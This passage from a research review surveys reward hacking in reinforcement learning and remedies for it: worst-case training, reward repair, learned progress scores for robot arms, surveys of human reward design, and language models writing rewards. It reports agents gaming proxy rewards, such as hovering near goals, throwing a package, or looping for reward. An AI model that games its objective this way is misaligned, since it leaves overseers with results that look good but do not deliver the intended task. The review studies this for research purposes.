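True returns are scaled so that the trusted policy scores 0. In the epidemic environment, ORPO scored −1.04, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, while the max-min agent scored 1.25. However, ORPO had the higher true return in traffic (16.91 compared with 12.70) and with the language model (8.30 compared with 5.38). The max-min agent did far better under the worst-case reward (−268 compared with about −19,600 in traffic), but it was trained to improve that reward. It gives up some performance under the true reward to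 protect against other possible rewards.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO trained the network that estimates D too little, so the network underestimated how unusual some of the agent's behaviour was. Extra training for this network roughly halved the time the traffic agent spent in situations the trusted policy never visited. In the diabetes environment, it increased the total training time from about 7 hours to 37.

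*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* changes the proxy reward instead of constraining the agent. The method repeatedly trains an agent on the current reward, pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction from which attempt in each pair a person would prefer. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tries to lower the reward for the worse attempt before raising it for the better one, which suits an agent that has found a loop of actions the proxy rewards too highly.

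In the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and tomato environments, the repaired reward produced true returns at least as high as every alternative tested, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. It worked even with a random reference policy. Each method had only three training runs. A program generated the preferences from the true reward; people would have to judge whole attempts to provide them, and attempts are 5,760 steps long in the diabetes environment.

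### How a learned progress score can go wrong

Both the true reward and the proxy are easy to calculate in these simulations. For a robot that relies on a camera, even the distance to the goal can be hard to measure, so designers often use a learned model of progress as the proximity term. A simple way to train one is to label each frame in videos of successful attempts by its position in the video, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the image and a written instruction.

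Such a model learns what each stage of a successful attempt looks like, but its training videos include no failures. If the arm carries the cup to the shelf and then drops it, the score may stay high because the image still shows an arm beside the shelf, which in the training videos meant that the task was almost finished. A spilled drink or an object pushed off the table doesn't match any stage of a successful attempt, so its score is essentially arbitrary. A model that scores single images also can't distinguish a cup coming to rest on the shelf from one sliding past. DSADF's text-similarity term has a related weakness, because an action can resemble a sub-goal without achieving it.

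These errors matter most when the score is used as the reward rather than as a potential, because the agent can then get more reward by finding images that the model scores too highly.

### DenseReward: simulated failures and a small total

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds failures to the training data. It divides moving an object into reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and placing, then disturbs one of these steps in a simulator. For example, shifting the target makes the gripper close on empty air, and random rotations during carrying make it drop the object. The progress label rises until the mistake and falls afterwards. Automatic checks discard attempts in which the planned failure did not happen, such as when a badly aimed gripper catches the object anyway.

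Further simulated and real recordings brought the total to 26,579 episodes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's predictions differed from the labels by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best of seven other models. When Fang and colleagues trained their model without the failures, its error rose to 0.131. That is still well below 0.230, so much of the model's advantage must come from something other than the failures, probably from training on the same kind of labels as in the test. The full model's error on recordings of real robots was 0.259, more than three times its overall error.

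The model's score supplements the success reward instead of replacing it. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for robot arms, the agent receives a score after every five actions, and its reward is

R = success + (5/T)·score

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. With T = 200, the agent receives at most 40 scores, each multiplied by 0.025, so they can't add up to more than 1. The success reward is also 1. Even an arm that waits at a score of 0.9 for the whole episode earns only 0.9, so a certain success is always worth more than waiting.

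Trying to finish the task may still earn less than waiting, because the attempt can fail. Halfway through the episode, waiting at a score of 0.9 would earn another 0.45. If a failed attempt drops the score to 0, trying to finish gives a higher average return only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time.

In LIBERO, agents trained with the added score succeeded about as often as agents trained on success alone, or more often. Fang and colleagues then tested the score on a real robot arm with a slightly different reward. The arm was penalized 1 point after each short sequence of actions until it finished the task. The score offset part of this penalty but was at most 1, so waiting could never earn a positive reward. Adding the score raised the success rate from 60% to 80% in stacking cups and from 40% to 70% in putting a ball in a basket.

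Each success rate comes from 10 trials, so these gains amount to two and three extra successes, which could be chance. The arm practised for only about 20 attempts on one task and 10 on the other, which is encouraging for learning speed but gave it little opportunity to find a loophole in the reward.

### Dream2Reward: scoring the latest movement

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, keep the successful demonstrations but score movements instead of positions. One network converts each camera image into a list of numbers. Another looks at four recent images and the instruction, and predicts how these numbers would change over the next half second in a successful attempt. The reward compares the predicted change with the change that actually happened:

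R = m·cos(angle) − 0.3·(1 − m)

The angle is between the two changes, and m is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger one. This gives the following rewards:

| Movement compared with the prediction | Reward |
|---|---|
| Same direction, same size | 1 |
| Same direction, half the size | 0.35 |
| No movement | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 |
| Opposite direction, four times the size | −0.475 |

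An arm that hovers near the goal is therefore penalised, unless the model predicts that a successful arm would also keep still. But the last row shows a possible loophole. An arm that advances in four normal movements earns 4, and if it returns in one movement four times as large, it loses only 0.475 and could then repeat the loop. This calculation ignores the overlap between successive half-second periods and the rescaling of rewards before training, and a real arm may be unable to move back that fast. The formula doesn't rule out such a loop, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

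Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward's reward with the progress score from Tan and colleagues' model, Robo-Dopamine, on two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Each agent trained on only one of the two rewards, and Zhang and colleagues used actual success only for testing. Agents trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither, although their reward often rose.

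Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch on the microwave task in two ways:

| Measure | Dream2Reward | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average reward (scaled from 0 to 1) and success rate late in training | 0.001 | 0.222 |
| Success rate in the 20% of tests with the highest reward | 100% | 0.5% |

The second measure is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the researchers scaled the rewards. When its Robo-Dopamine reward was highest, the agent almost never closed the microwave.

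This is direct evidence that agents can game the progress score, but not that they can game the complete method Tan and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues used the score directly as a proximity reward, whereas Tan and colleagues use it as a potential and add a success reward. A fairer comparison would have included the complete method.

### Measurements on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also scored 400 recorded attempts by real robots at four tasks, including putting a cucumber on a plate and packing a bag. Dream2Reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time. Robometer, a progress model that also learns from comparisons between attempts, did so 93% of the time, and Robo-Dopamine did so 41% of the time. The progress models' scores often stayed high after the robot dropped an object or got stuck.

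However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot's own policy, so some of the difference in scores may reflect how people and robots move rather than whether they succeeded.

In a further experiment, each model labelled 100 recorded attempts per task, and the robot used what it learned from these labels to improve a policy that imitated people. It then made 200 attempts with each version:

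| Source of the reward labels | Successes out of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 34 | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 56 | 28% |
| Dream2Reward | 69 | 34.5% |

The improvement over imitation is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead over Robometer could be. The robot learned only from recordings, so it couldn't find new ways to exploit the reward through practice. Success rates were low, and these robots are still far from mastering the tasks.

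### GORDON: distance to the goal plus a success bonus

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, return to measuring distance from the goal, but leave the robot out of the measurement. Their model represents each scene by its objects and the distances between them, and learns similar representations for the same stage of different demonstrations. The dense reward is minus the distance between the current representation and the average representation at the end of the demonstrations. A robot arm therefore does not increase its reward by just holding its hand near the goal.

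Two scenes can still have similar representations when only one of them is a success. A second model therefore estimates the probability that the task is complete, using the last 3% of each demonstration as examples of success. The reward includes a bonus of 5 when this probability is above a threshold. For long tasks, sharp rises in the reward mark the boundaries between sub-tasks, and the robot learns a separate reward and policy for each sub-task.

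Protopapa and colleagues tested this in simulation. On four long tasks, the average success rates were:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GORDON | 74.4% |
| Hand-written rewards for each sub-task | 49.0% |
| RoboHorizon, with rewards written by a language model | 39.1% |
| One hand-written reward for the whole task | 0% |
| XIRL or GraphIRL, two earlier learned distances | 0% |

The RoboHorizon figure comes from its developers' own tests in a different simulator, so it is only roughly comparable. GORDON, the hand-written sub-task rewards and RoboHorizon all divide the task into stages, while the methods that scored 0% do not. Dividing the task may therefore explain more of the gain than the learned distance does.

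A further test on one task, opening a box and putting two shoes in it, shows what the bonus contributes. Each row is for policies trained separately on the three sub-tasks and then run in order:

| Reward for each sub-task | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| Learned distance only | 0% |
| True success bonus only | 0% |
| Learned distance and true success bonus | 58.0% |
| Learned distance and learned success bonus | 81.5% |

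When rewarded only with the learned distance, the robot opened the box in 86.4% of attempts but placed the first shoe in 2.5%. It needed the bonus as well as the guidance from the distance to finish the task. The learned bonus appears to work better than the true one, but this may be chance because results with the true bonus varied widely between the five training runs.

The robot without the bonus may have been exploiting the distance reward by leaving the shoe somewhere that looked nearly right, or it may have been unable to place it. Success rates alone can't show which, but comparing the distance reward in the trained robot's failed and successful attempts would help.

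### Tests of gaming and tests of success

Only some of these remedies have direct evidence that they reduce gaming:

| Remedy | Tested against gaming | Tested against low success or other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues: penalty on visits | Yes, in four simulated environments | No separate test |
| Liu and colleagues: training for the worst case | Yes, in simulation and with a language model | Worst-case reward |
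| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*: corrected proxy | Yes, in four simulated environments | Number of preferences needed |
| Zhang and colleagues: scoring movements | Yes, on a simulated microwave task | Success on simulated and real robots |
| Fang and colleagues: simulated failures, small dense total | No | Prediction error, and success on simulated and real robots |
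| Protopapa and colleagues: learned distance and success bonus | No | Success in simulation, and separation of recorded successes from failures |

A higher success rate does not rule out gaming the reward, because better guidance can help an agent finish more often before it has practised enough to find a loophole. A direct test for gaming also covers only the amount of training the researchers tried. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, longer training on the repaired reward caused no harm in the traffic and epidemic environments, but in the diabetes environment the true return eventually fell.

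## Studies of how people and language models write rewards

Experienced researchers wrote most of the flawed rewards described so far. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to remove it. This is a rare indication of how often exploitation happens, although it covers only loopholes that somebody noticed. Eighteen had judged their reward by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example attempts, which can reveal a loophole before training starts.

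### Thirty people and one small grid

The same researchers also watched 30 people design a reward: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to train the best agent they could, with a $10 bonus for the top ten.

The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. Eating works only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

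The true reward is 1 on every step when the agent is fed. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants used a shaped reward.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the true reward does. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 16 participants (53%) had misstated the task. Two of the failures were:

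| State | True reward | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy for Participant 25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reward is highest in the best state and lowest in the worst. Participant 23's reward also ranks these states correctly, but it has the same flaw when the food is far away.

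By a rough calculation, Participant 23's reward favors eating when the food is three steps from the water, but staying at the water when the food is nine steps away. At nine steps, the agent often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, so trips to the food earn an average of about 0.4 per step, while staying at the water earns at least 0.44. At three steps, the trips earn about 0.65 per step.

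Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participant 23, one of the 30%, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Half pointed out a specific error at least once before changing the reward, while others picked some numbers more or less arbitrarily and waited to see what happened.

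This kind of tuning can produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm used to test it, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. To measure it, they retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

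One participant discarded a reward function that kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that kept it fed for only 0.2. The submitted function used values as high as 100 instead of 1, so the size of the values alone may have disrupted learning.

The 68% figure probably overstates how often participants showed bad judgement. "Clearly beat" meant a gain of four fed steps per episode, and an earlier reward had three chances to achieve it. A participant who correctly picked the best reward for their own algorithm could still count as having overfitted.

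In accompanying computational experiments, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each correction the learner makes) and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 of the participants' own rewards, the correlation between rankings under four different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

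Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because a discount factor of 0.5 makes the agent ignore almost everything more than a few steps away, which may change which policy is best as well as how easily the agent learns it. Even so, the results show that it is risky to compare two learning methods under a single hand-tuned reward, since a reward tuned for one method could make the other look worse than it is. ERA's reward, for example, was adjusted by trial and then used to compare two ways of assigning credit.

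For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward itself.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Published rewards have been checked more than rewards written in an hour for a grid world, but they have similar flaws. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive a car. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They tried to reconstruct the full reward and task for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers.

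They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no proof or good argument that this is safe |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from how people would |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours risks that people would reject |
| Loopholes | The reward encourages bad behaviour seen in trained agents |
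| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundancy | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. DSADF would get a warning on the last check because it doesn't state what ends a training episode.

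The risk check turns the numbers in a reward into a trade-off that people can judge. Suppose a reward gives 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the car crashes on one trip in 11, driving and staying parked have the same average return. If it crashes on one trip in 12, driving has the higher average return, but hardly anyone would ride in a car that crashes that often. The −10 penalty is therefore far too small, although the designer may have thought it was severe.

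On each of the first three checks, most or all of the driving rewards failed. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, overtake other cars, keep its distance, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These are often good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

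Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to find out how to achieve them. Their main worry is that shaping can seem to help because the agent learns faster, so the designer may not notice that the best policy under the new reward is worse than before. They recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately, reporting the return on both, and using a form of shaping with a proven guarantee, such as potential-based shaping. They also cite Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial values. Wiewiora proved that, for a learner with a table of Q-values, putting it into the initial values is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

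The argument against unexamined shaping is strong, but agents still need guidance. A car rewarded only on arrival faces the same exploration problem as the robot arm with the cup. The audit also depends partly on judgement, because driving has no agreed true reward and the line between an outcome and a hint is not always clear. Even if a reward fails the shaping check, the trained car may have driven well.

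### Eureka: automated trial and error

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to design rewards by trial and error. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained an agent on each one and scored the agents on the task itself. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms and the task score had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Each search ran for five rounds, producing 80 reward functions, and each task had five searches.

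The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of the tasks (83%), Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive, but Eureka's search had the advantage of choosing among dozens of candidates by their true scores.

Choosing rewards by true score protects against the crudest gaming, because an agent that hovers near the goal scores badly and the reward that trained it is rejected. But a chosen reward can still contain mistakes. One published reward for turning an object in a robot hand includes a penalty for spinning too fast. As printed, the formula subtracts almost 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 but less than 0.002 at a speed of 1.5, so the agent can avoid most of the penalty by spinning faster. Selection by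 score would remove this mistake only if it lowered the score.

### Reward Design Agent: watching the robot

A task score can also fail to measure how the agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. With a reward from Eureka's method, it threw the package there.

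The RDA system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into sub-tasks and write a reward with terms for each. After the agent has trained on this reward, GPT-5 uses images from several attempts to score each sub-task as failed, partly done or done, and explains what went wrong. It then revises the reward and can reword the sub-task that contributed most to any unintended behaviour. In one round, the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso, so GPT-5 changed the reward to count forward progress only while both hands touched the package.

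The comparison gave Eureka's method the same language model and the same computing budget. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the trained robots followed the instructions, on a scale rescaled to run up to 1:

| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks: rating | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: rating | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
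| Eureka's method | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| People (dense reward) | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

RDA's advantage is therefore mainly in how the humanoid does the task. The ratings may be somewhat too favourable to RDA, because it also uses a language model's opinion of the robot's behaviour to choose its rewards. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the review of images raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%, and adding sub-tasks raised success to 100%. With one candidate reward per round instead of eight, the full system succeeded only 20% of the time.

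The prompt requires GPT-5 to include a "large, one-time terminal reward" for success, but not to compare it with what the other terms could add up to. In a published reward for the package task, success earns 8, labeled large in a code comment, while the other terms can earn up to 1.1 per step. Success ends the episode, which can otherwise last 500 steps. With 188 steps left and the training discount factor of 0.98, waiting yields a higher discounted return than finishing immediately if it earns more than about 0.16 per step.

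In one logged attempt that looks very much like this, the humanoid had pushed the package almost to the target by step 312, then leaned against it, nearly motionless, until step 499. GPT-5's explanation was imprecise placement, which is possible. The terms in the log also differ from those in the published code, so the exact incentive is uncertain.

In another attempt, a robot arm held a charger in front of a socket until time ran out. This time GPT-5 did recognise that the reward encouraged hovering, and a revised reward added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. That term also rewards the arm for waiting very close to the socket, but it gives the arm a much clearer direction to move in. RDA was the only method that solved this task.

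Sub-task rewards can also interfere with each other. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues consistently found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

### Diagnosing a model's mistakes

Both systems search through many rewards, which takes a lot of computation. RDA needed 240 to 360 hours of GPU time for one humanoid task. Wang and colleagues instead tried to repair a single reward with a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly on grid tasks such as fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal.

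The model's first drafts commonly failed in two ways. One was reward flooding, in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for success. One draft gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. The other was misunderstanding the environment, for example by confusing the number for "turn left" with the number for "move forward". Less often, the rewards were too small to guide the agent.

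After 500 practice episodes, an automatic check looks at the average reward and the success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the check reports possible gaming. If both are below 0.1, it reports that the added rewards may be too weak. The model gets this diagnosis, the numbers and a list of common mistakes, and can revise its reward up to three times. The table shows how often agents succeeded after full training:

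| Task | No added reward | Model's first draft | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a great deal on the first two tasks. On the last two, the agent did worse with any added reward than with none, regardless of who wrote it.

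Further experiments suggest that the list of common mistakes accounted for much of the improvement. When the model received only the numbers, its revised rewards led to success rates of 68.6% on the first task and 11.5% on the second. Adding the list raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The diagnosis therefore accounts for at most the remaining 10 and 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

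Wang and colleagues then gave the model the list and a full description of the environment before its first draft. First drafts improved to 79.2% on the first task and 52.1% on the second, and errors in using the environment's code disappeared. Revision now raised the score on the first task to 94.6% but lowered it on the second to 46.5%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached 91.1% and 84.2% with its first drafts and 99.9% on both tasks after revision. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first draft and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Diagnosis worked about as well as writing two drafts, keeping the better one and revising it twice from the numbers alone.

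The check for gaming also raised false alarms. In a test with only three runs per version, removing it increased success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. An agent that is still learning may collect sub-goal bonuses well before it can finish the task, and a high reward with few successes is then a sign of progress. The check failed completely on running and hopping tasks, which have no success criterion. The reward was high and the success rate was zero every time, so the check reported gaming, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

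### Mistakes that people and models share

People and language models both tend to judge a reward one step at a time. Participant 25 ranked four states and gave the agent an incentive to drink forever. Claude Haiku gave 0.02 for a step forward, and GPT-5 treated 8 as a large reward without multiplying the other terms by the length of the episode. In all these cases, whether the agent receives a bonus once or repeatedly matters more than whether the bonus's size looks reasonable.

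Models make some mistakes that people seem less likely to make, such as misreading action numbers, though a fuller description largely prevents them. Models can also try far more rewards. Eureka tested 80 in one search, while participants in the grid study averaged about four in an hour. More attempts help only if the test for choosing among them measures the right thing, and a learned progress model used as that test would make errors of its own.

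None of these studies gave people and language models the same task, information and number of attempts. The human rewards in the robot comparisons came with the benchmarks, whereas RDA selected its rewards using the same learning algorithm as in the final test. The low correlations in the grid study suggest that selecting rewards this way could be a substantial advantage. Each of the three language-model studies also used a single type of learning algorithm for its main results, so it is unclear how well the rewards would work with another.

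The 53% figure for misstated tasks is also imprecise, because with 30 participants the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The participants were mostly students, had an hour, and could set only four numbers. They could not write a progress reward or a one-time bonus, so the study can't show whether people with those options avoid the trap.

Because the grid was small, Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy for each reward, which is much harder to do for a robot. They could therefore find flaws even if no trained agent had discovered them. The language-model studies measured what agents did after limited training. A reward that passed their tests could still favour a policy that no agent had yet found, as the reward for image-goal navigation did before a larger network was trained on it.
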